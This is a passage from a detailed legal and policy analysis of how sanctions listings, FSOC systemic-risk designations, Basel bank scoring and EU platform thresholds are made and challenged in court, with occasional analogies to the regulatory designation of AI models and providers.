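American substantial-evidence review does not require judges to verify the facts in this way. A federal trial court in Washington applied that standard in *Kadi v. Geithner* (2012) and upheld Kadi's American listing, sixteen months before he won in Luxembourg. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because OFAC gave the American judge a much larger file than the Commission ever had. Still, an American court might accept the second-hand report behind the third allegation, of what a militant said in 1995, as one item among several, whereas in *Kadi II* it carried no weight without some way to check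 it.

On the second allegation, the court said that the information about the 1992 hiring was too old to support the listing on its own, though it did not say the information was false. For a frontier model, which can change quickly, a comparable gap might be a few months if the provider has since retrained the model or added safeguards.

Under the European rule, a listing stands if at least one reason for it is specific, backed by evidence and sufficient by itself, even if all the others fail. The court explained that a freeze is meant to prevent harm. If one sound reason justifies the listing, it would make little sense to release the money because an official had added a weak one. The D.C. Circuit was more cautious in the PMOI's 2010 case, where it refused to uphold the listing on part of the record alone. A drawback of the European rule is that officials risk little by adding doubtful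 accusations, which the person then has to answer and the public may believe.

### The UN Ombudsperson

In December 2009, fifteen months after *Kadi I*, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the Al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. People on other UN lists cannot use this procedure.

A petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson, who spends four to six months collecting information from governments. In the next two to four months the Ombudsperson puts that information to the petitioner, usually in an interview and often in person, and then sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since June 2024 the petitioner has had a right to a redacted copy of the whole report instead of a summary. The committee removed Lionel Dumont from the sanctions list on 21 February 2025, nearly fourteen months after his petition reached it on 28 December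 2023.

The test is whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Malanjum, 2024) describes this as a fresh assessment, not a review of the original decision. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was then the Ombudsperson, and national judgments did not bind him. He also wrote that petitioners had received no due process when the committee listed them, so governments that wanted to keep them on the list had to provide more than the published summary.

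The Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect sixty days after the committee finishes considering it, unless the committee decides unanimously to keep the name. Any member can also refer the case to the full Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. So the Ombudsperson cannot give a binding ruling, and *Kadi II* held that the procedure still fell short of effective judicial protection. But according to the United Nations, the committee had not overturned any of the recommendations by 2024.

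Malanjum (2025) reports in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente* that the office had accepted 112 petitions by that date. The committee had decided 105 of them after the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, it had removed 67 people and 28 organisations from its list. It removed another entry in June 2025, according to a UN notice reposted by Bahamas Customs, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

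The 69 per cent success rate is remarkably high compared with the record of listed parties in American courts, but it doesn't mean that two thirds of the list was wrong. Petitioners choose to apply, so they may not represent everyone on the list, and someone who did support Al-Qaeda twenty years ago can succeed by showing that he has stopped. Many others may not know that they can apply, which Malanjum thought could explain the low number of petitions. The figures do suggest that names stay on a list long after the reasons for listing them have expired if nobody has to review the listings.

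The office is also fragile. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on approval of the UN budget. He once had to cancel an interview with a petitioner because there was no money for the trip. The committee gave him two more months, and he made the trip in that time. He resigned in March 2025, effective October. The Security Council has extended the office's mandate until June 2027 (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*).

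### Secret evidence in Luxembourg

*Kadi II* also explained how judges should treat evidence that an authority will show to them but not to the listed person. They first decide whether the need for secrecy is genuine. If it isn't, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, they ignore it. If the need is genuine, they look for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and consider how far they can trust evidence that the person has had no chance to answer.

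The General Court turned this into a procedure in 2015, in Article 105 of its rules. An authority can submit material that concerns the security of the EU or its member states, or their international relations, and explain why the other side should not see it. The judges can order a non-confidential version or a summary. They may base a judgment on undisclosed material only if it is essential to the case, and only as far as strictly necessary. They must also take account of the other side's inability to comment on it. The rules do not provide for a security-cleared lawyer to represent the other side.

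Governments have almost never used this procedure. No published judgment from its early years, or from the first wave of Russia cases, appears to have relied on secret evidence under Article 105. Intelligence agencies are probably reluctant to send their files to a court that might discount them. The Council prefers to build its cases from newspaper articles, company websites and other public material, which it can easily disclose. This is fairer to the listed party, but the Council may lose a case in which a government has good evidence that it won't share.

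### Russia, and listing the winner again

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU added names quickly, and by May 2025 it had listed more than 2,400 people and organisations over the war. The General Court has rejected many of the challenges to these listings, including those of the businessmen Roman Abramovich and Alisher Usmanov. Those who won had usually shown that the evidence did not meet the legal criterion for listing.

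Violetta Prigozhina, whose son Yevgeny Prigozhin founded the Wagner mercenary group, won her case in March 2023. The Council had said that she owned one of his companies, but she had given up her shares in 2017, and being his mother was not enough to justify sanctions. The racing driver Nikita Mazepin won in March 2024 on similar grounds. His father's company had sponsored his Formula 1 team, but he had since lost his seat, and the Council could not show that the two still shared business interests. In April 2024 the General Court ruled for Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman, major shareholders in Russia's Alfa Group. The court thought the evidence might show some closeness to President Vladimir Putin, but not that they had supported the policies against Ukraine described in the sanctions criterion.

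Aven and Fridman stayed on the list because the judgment annulled only the decisions up to March 2023. The EU renews these listings every six months, and the Council had adopted new decisions since then. In June 2023 the Council also broadened the criterion for businesspeople, so it no longer had to connect them to a sector that provided the Russian government with substantial revenue. An applicant who spends two years challenging one decision may therefore have to challenge several later ones too.

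The Council of the EU has long relisted parties after courts annulled their listings. Iran's state shipping line, IRISL, won the annulment of its listing in September 2013. The Council had shown that IRISL carried arms in breach of a UN embargo, but the criterion for listing concerned support for nuclear proliferation. Within weeks the Council added a criterion for those who had violated the UN's sanctions, and in November it relisted the company. The General Court upheld the new listing in 2017, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2019. The Council both writes the criteria for EU sanctions and chooses the names, whereas in the Tornado Cash case the Fifth Circuit told the US Treasury to ask Congress for a wider law. If a listing is in a regulation, its annulment takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed, which gives the Council about two months to find better grounds.

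The Council can defend relisting someone on new grounds after a court annuls the first listing. An annulment for poor evidence doesn't show that the person is harmless, and it would be odd if one badly prepared file protected someone forever. The new grounds also have to pass the same tests. The Council relisted the PMOI in July 2008 because of a French criminal investigation, after a British tribunal had found Britain's ban on the group unjustifiable. That December the General Court annulled the listing, the group's third win there, because the Council had not disclosed the new grounds beforehand and France would not let the judges see part of the evidence. The EU took the group off its list in January 2009, more than three years before the State Department removed it from the American one.

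### The British approach

Britain has run its own sanctions since leaving the EU, under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018. The threshold for designation is low: a minister needs only "reasonable grounds to suspect" that someone meets the legal criteria. Judges can hear secret evidence in that person's absence. A special advocate, who is a security-cleared lawyer, can argue on the person's behalf but normally cannot discuss the secret evidence with them.

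Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen born in the Soviet Union, had worked with Abramovich for many years and sat on the board of Evraz, a steel and mining company with large operations in Russia. The Foreign Secretary designated him in March 2022, soon after he resigned from the board. Because he was British, the restrictions applied to him anywhere in the world, and he needed a government licence even for ordinary spending. He lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The UK Supreme Court dismissed his appeal by four votes to one in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025).

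The dispute was mostly about proportionality, meaning whether the designation did enough good to justify its effect on Shvidler's rights. The government argued that it might lead him to press Abramovich or speak out against the war, and would discourage others from similar business with Russia. Lord Sales and Lady Rose, writing for the majority, held that judges must assess proportionality themselves, not merely ask whether the minister was rational. But they gave the government wide latitude on foreign policy and national security, where ministers have more expertise and answer to Parliament. They did not require proof that this one designation would influence Russia, because sanctions work through their combined effect and may have to be harsh and open-ended to work.

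Lord Leggatt dissented. He saw no convincing link between freezing Shvidler's property and changing Russian policy, and thought the majority had accepted the government's assertions when it should have asked for evidence. Shvidler had done nothing unlawful and had already left Evraz. Lord Leggatt was particularly troubled that the state could indefinitely stop a citizen from using his own property, partly to get him to make political statements.

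The dissent is more convincing about Shvidler himself, since the government never showed how he could influence anyone in Moscow. The majority's point about combined effect is harder to dismiss, because no sanctions programme would survive if every listed person could get off the list by showing that their own listing made no difference.

*Shvidler* and *Kadi II* differ less than their results suggest. Kadi denied the facts, while Shvidler accepted most of them and disputed whether they justified the freeze, a question on which European judges also defer. An AI provider would be in Kadi's position if it said a test result was wrong, and in Shvidler's if it accepted the result but thought the restrictions pointless. Before the Supreme Court ruled in July 2025, no British court appears to have quashed a Russia designation under the 2018 Act. Those removed from the list came off because ministers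 changed their minds, as they did in 2023 about the banker Oleg Tinkov, who had publicly condemned the war.

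## Systemically important financial firms, 2010 to 2026

The US government can designate a financial company as systemically important without accusing it of wrongdoing. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators. Under section 113 of the Act, FSOC may put a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company could endanger the whole financial system. This process is a closer precedent for designating an AI provider than a sanctions list is. The company may be profitable and well run, it stays in business after the designation, and officials are worried about a disaster that may never happen.

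Congress was thinking above all of American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' losses on mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve did not supervise AIG, but in September 2008 it had to lend AIG $85 billion because so many banks were relying on those promises. The Act imposed stricter standards on every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold that Congress raised in 2018. Insurers, lenders and fund managers differ too much for a single threshold to work, so Congress told FSOC to decide about them one at a time.

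### How FSOC designates a company

FSOC's ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal financial agencies, and an independent insurance expert. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Secretary's, so a full council needs seven votes and the Secretary alone can block a designation.

A company is eligible only if at least 85 per cent of its revenue comes from financial activities, or at least 85 per cent of its assets relate to them. FSOC must then find that the company meets one of two tests:

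- "material financial distress" at the company could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States; or
- the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could pose such a threat, even without distress.

Congress listed ten factors for FSOC to consider, including the company's borrowing, its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. An eleventh item lets FSOC add any other "risk-related factors" it considers appropriate.

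In guidance published in 2012 after public comment, FSOC sorted the ten factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability (whether other firms could take over the company's services) to judge how far the damage from a company's distress might spread. It would use leverage (how much the company borrows relative to its own capital), dependence on short-term loans and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC later lost its most important case because of this seemingly administrative step.

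A company can get a hearing before it is designated. FSOC sends it a written notice of the proposed decision, with reasons, and the company has 30 days to ask for a hearing. FSOC must hold the hearing within 30 days of the request, though it may limit the company to written material. It must then decide within 60 days of the hearing, after which the company has 30 days to sue.

In an emergency, FSOC can shorten or skip these steps by the same two-thirds vote. It must then notify the company within 24 hours and offer it a hearing soon afterwards. This rule puts the urgency exception in writing, with deadlines that the sanctions statutes lack. FSOC must also reassess every designation at least once a year, whereas the State Department can go five years without reviewing a terrorist listing if the group files no petition.

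### Three stages and four companies

FSOC did most of its work before any of those deadlines began to run. In Stage 1 of the 2012 procedure, it applied numerical thresholds to public data and to data that regulators already had. A company moved on if it had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other lines:

- $30 billion of credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if the company defaults) written on it by others;
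- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities;
- $20 billion in debt;
- assets of more than 15 times its equity;
- short-term debt of more than 10 per cent of its assets.

In Stage 2, FSOC examined each of these companies more closely, again using mostly public and regulatory sources. It kept its work in both stages confidential, so a company learned that it was under scrutiny only at Stage 3, when FSOC invited it to submit information.

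In June 2013, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) proposed to designate its first nonbank financial companies: AIG, the life insurer Prudential Financial, and GE Capital, the lending arm of the industrial company General Electric. AIG and GE Capital did not ask for a hearing, and FSOC designated them in July. Prudential asked for one, but FSOC designated it in September. Roy Woodall, the council's insurance expert, dissented. FSOC had assumed that Prudential's insurance subsidiaries might all fail together while policyholders rushed to cash in their policies, and Woodall thought this was implausible. Prudential did not challenge the designation in court.

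MetLife, another life insurer, learned on 16 July 2013 that it had reached Stage 3. Over the year starting that September, its representatives met FSOC's staff twelve times, and it submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC proposed the designation on 4 September 2014, held a hearing on 3 November, and approved it by nine votes to one on 18 December, with Woodall again dissenting. MetLife sued in January 2015.

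MetLife got far more procedure than anyone on a sanctions list has had. It had seventeen months' warning, knew FSOC's reasons, and had answered most of them in writing. Its lawsuit was therefore mostly about whether FSOC had reasoned properly.

### MetLife's case

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer first dealt with MetLife's argument that FSOC had no power over it. Dodd-Frank takes its definition of financial activities from an older banking statute, which refers to insuring against loss "in any State" and to investments that comply with "relevant State law". MetLife argued that foreign insurance therefore didn't count. More than 30 per cent of its assets and more than a quarter of its revenue were abroad, so excluding foreign insurance would have put it below the 85 per cent threshold for financial activities.

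FSOC called this disingenuous, because in 2000, when MetLife wanted to register as a financial holding company, it had told the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business. Collyer agreed with FSOC on the law. MetLife had changed its argument during the lawsuit, and she would not consider points it had never put to FSOC. Those points would have failed anyway, because the foreign subsidiaries were at least "related to" financial activities, which is enough under the assets test. Under the rule about new points, a designated company can lose any argument it does not put to the agency first, including those it would rather save for a judge.

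Collyer then ruled that FSOC had not followed its own guidance. In 2012 FSOC had said that three of the six categories would help it assess a company's vulnerability to distress. When it designated MetLife, it assumed distress had happened and used all six categories only to assess the effects. Its lawyers argued that the weaknesses that make a company vulnerable also make its troubles spread, and that FSOC had never committed to estimating a probability. Collyer quoted a sentence from the guidance saying that companies with heavy borrowing and little regulation are "more likely to be more vulnerable", and read it as a commitment to consider the likelihood of distress.

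An agency may change its policy, but under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, a 2009 Supreme Court decision about broadcasting, it normally has to show that it knows it is making a change and give good reasons. It needs more detailed reasons if people have relied on the old policy, as MetLife had in its submissions. FSOC denied making any change until the hearing, when its lawyer argued for the first time that, if there had been a change, FSOC had explained it. Collyer noted that an agency could hardly have explained a change it denied making, and she found no such explanation.

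FSOC also departed from its guidance on what counts as a threat. The guidance had defined a threat as an impairment of the financial system "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". In the MetLife decision, FSOC added up other firms' exposures to MetLife, noting, for example, that the holders of $30.6 billion of securities backed by the company "could sustain losses". It never estimated how large the losses would be, who would bear them, or how they would reach the wider economy. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".

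MetLife had asked FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its total. Suppose a bank lends an insurer $100 million and takes bonds worth the same amount as security. If the insurer fails, the bank keeps the bonds and loses little. FSOC would still count the full $100 million, because the bank might sell the bonds in a hurry and push down their price for everyone else. That worry is reasonable, but FSOC analysed such forced sales separately, and it did not estimate the damage there either.

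Collyer added that FSOC's way of counting might have suited the second legal test, under which interconnectedness alone can be enough. But FSOC had relied only on the first test, and a court judges an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave. An agency regulating AI could make the same mistake with test scores. A high score on a virology exam would be comparable to an exposure, and the agency would still need to explain how the model's answers could lead to the harm the statute describes.

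### Ignoring the cost

The ruling's other ground came from *Michigan v. EPA* (2015). A statute allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate power stations' emissions if doing so was "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided to regulate them without considering the cost, which it had estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court held that an agency cannot reasonably call a regulation appropriate while treating its cost as irrelevant.

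FSOC had likewise refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. It pointed out that other parts of Dodd-Frank expressly require agencies to weigh costs and that section 113 does not. Collyer relied on the eleventh factor because it contains the word "appropriate". That factor covers only "risk-related" matters, so she also had to explain why cost is one. She drew on MetLife's argument, which FSOC had never answered, that billions of dollars in new expenses could weaken the company and make distress more likely.

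FSOC also said that nobody could know the cost yet, because the Federal Reserve had not written its standards for designated insurers. This was true, but FSOC had assumed the benefits of the same unwritten standards. It had also called cost irrelevant, rather than saying that it would consider cost later.

After finding these errors, Collyer did not decide MetLife's other claims, including its claim that FSOC had denied it due process by withholding much of the record behind the decision. The ruling therefore does not settle whether FSOC must disclose its file in the way that *NCRI* and *Ralls* require for unclassified evidence. The public saw even less than MetLife did, because the parties had filed much of the material under seal. Better Markets, an advocacy group, asked Collyer to release it. She refused, but in 2017 the D.C. Circuit told her to reconsider.

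On 30 March 2016 the judge rescinded MetLife's designation. Dodd-Frank allows a judge in such a case only to dismiss the lawsuit or order FSOC to rescind, so she could not send the designation back to FSOC while leaving it in force (remand without vacatur). MetLife was therefore free of its designation on the day it won, whereas the PMOI won twice in Washington and stayed on the list both times. Congress can apparently ensure that a successful challenger is released immediately by adding one sentence to the statute, but the public then loses any protection from the designation while the agency starts again.

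### Likelihood or consequence

The best criticism of the ruling begins with the first legal test, under which FSOC must decide whether distress at the company "could pose a threat". The natural reading is that FSOC should assume the distress and consider its consequences. The U.S. Chamber and ICI, which represent American business and the fund industry, argued on appeal that the statute itself requires FSOC to find first that the company is vulnerable. Collyer did not hold that the statute requires this. She relied on FSOC's own guidance, and accepted that FSOC had authority to interpret the statute.

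FSOC thought a likelihood test would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" bar, and AIG's near-failure gave it good reason to think so. The rating agency Standard & Poor's kept AIG in its second-highest category until the day before the Federal Reserve rescued it. An official who asked in 2007 how likely AIG was to fail would probably have dropped it from consideration. Disasters of this kind are rare and each has different causes, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next one. FSOC could reasonably argue that when the damage would be enormous, it makes sense to prepare for it without first agreeing on the odds.

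But the odds do affect how much good a designation can do. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $2 trillion, and supervision would cut the yearly chance of it from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The designation is then worth $2 billion a year. If the chance was only 0.01 per cent before supervision, even perfect supervision is worth no more than $200 million a year, and the designation could easily cost more than that. This is difficult for FSOC to judge because nobody can tell a chance of 0.2 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent for a company that has never failed.

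A sensible compromise would be to make the agency describe how the company might get into trouble and say how plausible that is, without requiring a number. Woodall had asked for something like this in his dissents. It is also compatible with Collyer's ruling on vulnerability, which seems right given what FSOC had published.

The ruling on cost is weaker. Congress let FSOC decide which extra factors were appropriate, but Collyer required it to consider cost. In linking cost to risk, she also assumed that rules meant to make MetLife safer would make it more fragile, which is possible but needs evidence. Adrian Vermeule, Peter Strauss and many other law professors supported FSOC on appeal; MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016) lists them.

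As with financial firms, the potential consequences of an AI model are easier to assess than their likelihood. A laboratory can test what someone could do with a model, but it is far harder to estimate how many people would try and how many of them would succeed. A legislature could lawfully tell an agency to designate models based on consequences alone, and *MetLife* would not prevent this. But a designation would be open to legal challenge if the agency had promised to consider likelihood and then didn't.

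### The end of the appeal, and three other exits

As soon as the opinion became public, the government promised to appeal, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported. The D.C. Circuit heard argument that October. Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks later, and in April 2017 he ordered the Treasury to review the designation process. The court put the case on hold. In January 2018 FSOC and MetLife agreed to drop the appeal, so no appeals court has ruled on Collyer's reasoning. Her decision does not bind other judges because it came from a trial court.

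GE Capital shed its designation by shrinking. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. It sold property loans and other lending operations, spun off its American credit-card company and gave up its US bank deposits. By early 2016 GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half. It had also cut its commercial paper, very short-term borrowing that lenders can suddenly stop renewing in a crisis, from over $40 billion to about $5 billion.

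GE Capital applied for release on 31 March 2016, the day after Collyer's ruling, and FSOC rescinded the designation that June. FSOC explained that the company was less connected to other large institutions, no longer depended on short-term funding, and had stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. Each change addressed one of the concerns behind the original designation, so GE Capital knew what it had to change.

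General Electric might have sold much of its finance arm even without the designation, because its shareholders had disliked the arm's size since 2008, but escaping expensive federal supervision was one of the attractions of selling. Banks and investment firms bought the loans, and some of these buyers had lighter supervision than GE Capital. An AI provider could similarly get a designation lifted by retraining the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it from sale, as long as the agency has said which finding led to the designation and other people don't already have copies of the weights.

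Under the new administration, FSOC released AIG from designation in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. AIG was much smaller than in 2008, but FSOC had also come to doubt parts of its earlier analysis, including how quickly policyholders would withdraw money. Prudential had more assets than when FSOC designated it. No nonbank company has been under a section 113 designation since Prudential's release.

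One company lost its designation because a judge found fault with the decision, one because it had changed its business, and two at least partly because different officials looked at similar facts and saw less danger. The yearly reassessment made the last two removals possible. It protects companies by allowing an unnecessary designation to be lifted, but it also means that a designation may not outlast the administration that made it.

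### Rewriting the guidance

In December 2019 FSOC replaced the 2012 guidance with a version that adopted almost everything MetLife's lawyers had argued for. The Biden administration removed these changes in FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023). In March 2026 FSOC proposed to restore most of them (Federal Register, 2026).

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
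| Likelihood of distress | FSOC would assess vulnerability | FSOC would assess likelihood | Removed | FSOC would assess likelihood |
| Costs and benefits | No commitment | Benefits must justify costs | Removed | Benefits must justify costs |
| Industry-wide measures first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | "Significant damage" to the economy | "Severe damage" to the economy | "Substantially impair" the system's support for economic activity | "Severe damage" to the economy |

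The third row matters most in practice. Under its activities-based approach, FSOC first looks for risky products or practices across the market and asks the existing regulators to deal with them. It considers designating a company only if that fails. The argument for this is the same one that favours general rules over designations. A designated company bears costs that its competitors avoid, and business may move to them.

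The argument against this approach is that it slows designation. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2023 that by some estimates a designation under the 2019 guidance would take six years. That is longer than most AI models have been commercially available. FSOC concedes in the Federal Register notice that starting with activities and weighing costs may delay its response to a threat that a designation would handle better.

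The 2026 proposal's treatment of likelihood is fairly close to the compromise above. FSOC would estimate a company's chance of distress using market prices and accounting models where it can, and qualitative evidence and past failures otherwise. It would assume a weak economy and a financial industry already under stress, so a company could not point to good results in a good year. FSOC says it would not have to find distress "reasonably likely". It would use the estimate to help work out the benefits of designation, and a low figure would not automatically clear the company.

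The proposal also gives companies a chance to do what GE Capital did, but before designation. After a preliminary evaluation, FSOC would identify changes that the company or its regulators could make, and it generally expects them to address a serious risk within 180 days. This seems like a good arrangement for a danger that builds up over years, because the public gets a safer company without a lawsuit and the company avoids the stigma of designation. A six-month wait is harder to defend when the danger is already present, though FSOC would keep its emergency power.

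The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) traces the likelihood and cost tests to Collyer's opinion. It also notes that FSOC would, for the first time, count impediments to economic growth among the possible risks to financial stability. FSOC says that burdensome regulation can be such an impediment, so it may come to see its own designations as a risk to financial stability.

Christina Skinner, the Treasury official in charge of the council's work, said that "the bar for designation is set very high", according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission and has a vote on the council, thought Congress should abolish the designation power. The council voted unanimously to publish the proposal, as ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) noted with approval.

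FSOC had not adopted the proposal by autumn 2026. On 15 July, its members discussed the public comments and were still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reports that at their next meeting, on 29 September, they voted only on the budget and the minutes. The 2023 guidance therefore remained formally in force, although the officials in charge had already said they disagreed with it.

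This made little difference, because FSOC had not designated a nonbank company since MetLife in 2014. FSOC had the looser 2023 rules for more than a year while Yellen was Treasury Secretary and designated no companies, so strict guidance can't fully explain the lack of designations. FSOC may have seen no suitable company, or may have decided after *MetLife* that a designation was not worth the years of work and the lawsuit. The power can do some good even when unused if it deters companies from risky business, but they presumably fear it less after several years of disuse.

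FSOC maintains that its guidance does not bind it, and it may depart from the guidance if it explains why. But in 2019 it also promised to ask for public comment before any change to the guidance, which is why each reversal takes months. A company can win a lawsuit over the guidance, yet any new administration can replace it in about a year. A legislature that cares whether an agency considers likelihood or cost would do better to specify this in the statute.

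### A formula for banks

Regulators took most of the discretion out of the equivalent decision for international banks. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, has published a yearly list of global systemically important banks, with about thirty names. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, designed the formula behind it. The formula uses thirteen indicators from each bank's accounts, in five categories with equal weight:

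- size;
- business across borders;
- interconnectedness, such as loans to and from other financial firms;
- substitutability, such as the volume of payments that the bank handles for others;
- complexity, such as its holdings of derivatives.

The score depends on the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks:

score = 10,000 × Σ *wᵢ* × (*xᵢ* / *Xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the bank's figure for one indicator, *Xᵢ* is the total for the whole sample, and *wᵢ* is the indicator's weight. A bank goes on the list at 130 points. A bank with 4 per cent of the sample's total size and 1 per cent of the total for every other indicator gets 80 points for size and 80 for the other four categories combined. Its score is therefore 160, and it must hold extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises in steps for higher scores. If the bank's share of total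 size falls to 2.4 per cent and its other shares stay the same, its score falls to 128 and it leaves the list.

The Basel Committee measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately ignores how likely the failure is, which is the position FSOC took in its dispute with MetLife. The Committee stated this approach from the start. National supervisors may still use judgment to add a bank below the cut-off or move one to a higher step, but only in exceptional cases and with documented reasons that other supervisors review.

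A formula is quick and predictable, and it leaves officials little room to single out a company they dislike. A bank can check the arithmetic itself and plan its business around the result. The main drawback is that it can also use this knowledge to lower its score. Some banks have cut back their derivatives and short-term lending at the end of the year, when supervisors took the figures, and expanded again in January. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. AI developers could respond to a computing threshold in similar ways.

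Another weakness is that the score is relative. If every large bank doubled its derivatives, no bank's score would change, though the system would be more dangerous. And if the industry became much safer, the biggest firms would still be on the list.

The Financial Stability Board tried a similar method for insurers. Its first list, published on 18 July 2013, included MetLife, which had learned two days earlier that it had reached Stage 3. The industry objected that insurers' products and accounts differ too much between countries for such a ranking. The board stopped updating the list after 2016 and abandoned it in 2022 in favour of monitoring risky activities across the insurance sector.

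## Thresholds and rebuttal in European law: platforms and AI models, 2022 to 2026

European legislators have also used numerical thresholds to limit official discretion, first for online platforms in 2022 and then for AI models in the 2024 AI Act. Under some of these laws, a company that crosses the threshold can still argue that it doesn't belong in the regulated class. The AI Act repeats some of the platform laws' wording, and companies have been suing over platform designations since 2023, so those cases are the best available guide to how a dispute about an AI model would go.

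### Two ways to designate a platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals mainly with illegal and harmful content. Its strictest rules apply to "very large online platforms", which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess the risks their services create and pay for yearly independent audits. The European Commission designates a platform once it reaches the threshold. The company can dispute the count, but it cannot avoid designation by showing that its service is harmless. A platform loses its designation if it stays below the threshold for a full year.

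The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with economic power. A company becomes a "gatekeeper" if it meets three requirements, each of which has its own numbers:

- It has a significant impact on the EU market. The DMA presumes this if the company offers the same service in at least three member states and either had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or was worth at least €75 billion in the last one.
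- It runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The DMA presumes this at 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- Its position is entrenched and durable. The DMA presumes this if the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

Each of these is a rebuttable presumption, so meeting the thresholds counts as proof unless the company shows otherwise. A company has two months to notify the Commission that it has crossed the thresholds, and it may include arguments against designation. The Commission then has 45 working days to accept the arguments, reject them and designate the company, or open a market investigation to examine them in depth.

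Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on ByteDance's appeal hearing, describes how some services avoided designation. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. It opened investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and decided not to designate any of them. Opera, a rival browser company, challenged the Microsoft decision in court, so the Commission can also be sued for not designating a service. Every service that got such an investigation avoided designation, which explains why ByteDance fought so hard over what a company must show to get one.

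### ByteDance and the standard for rebuttal

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, but its worldwide value was above €75 billion, which was enough to meet the financial threshold. The company argued that most of this value came from China, that it had no "ecosystem" (a set of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave), that many TikTok users also used rival apps, and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook or Instagram. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied a week later. On 5 September the Commission designated ByteDance without opening an investigation. The process took nine weeks, compared with seventeen months for MetLife's designation.

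The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), which rejected ByteDance's suit, sets out the standard for rebuttal. ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to get an investigation. The court cited the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the DMA, and required arguments that show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. The company has the burden of proof, whereas *Kadi II* put it on the authority.

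The court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company may use, which need not be numerical but must relate directly to one of the presumptions. ByteDance had also argued that the DMA was meant to help challengers like TikTok, and that compliance costs would make it harder for the company to expand. The court agreed with the Commission that these arguments were irrelevant. A company therefore cannot rebut a DMA presumption with the cost argument that helped MetLife.

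The court also rejected ByteDance's factual arguments. It said that a company can spend money earned in China on strengthening its position in Europe, and that ByteDance had not shown that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this. It was not surprised that TikTok's users also had accounts on Facebook and Instagram, which had been in Europe longer.

### Errors that did not matter

The General Court found that the Commission had made mistakes but upheld the designation. The Commission had erred in law by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant on the ground that the company met the alternative test based on its value. Low turnover cannot rebut the presumption by itself, but together with other evidence it might show that a company's presence in Europe is too small to matter. The court excused the error because ByteDance's other arguments had failed, so the turnover could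 not have changed the result.

The Commission had also violated ByteDance's right to be heard. It wrote in its decision that ByteDance did have an ecosystem, including the video-editing app CapCut, but it had never told the company this. The DMA does not list this kind of designation among the decisions that require a hearing, but the court held that the right applied anyway because it comes from Article 41 of the EU's Charter.

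A violation leads to annulment only if the company shows that it could have defended itself better and that a different outcome "cannot be totally ruled out". ByteDance failed this test because most of the Commission's reasoning assumed, in the company's favour, that it had no ecosystem, and that reasoning was enough on its own to support the decision. For similar reasons, the court excused the Commission's failure to show ByteDance two online articles it had cited about how much time people spend on TikTok.

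Under this test, an authority can protect its decision by giving several independent reasons for it, because if one rests on evidence the company never saw, the others may still be enough. This is closer to the Ninth Circuit's treatment of harmless error than to the D.C. Circuit's. The Commission did meet ByteDance at least five times before the decision and exchanged letters with it, so the company was hardly taken by surprise overall.

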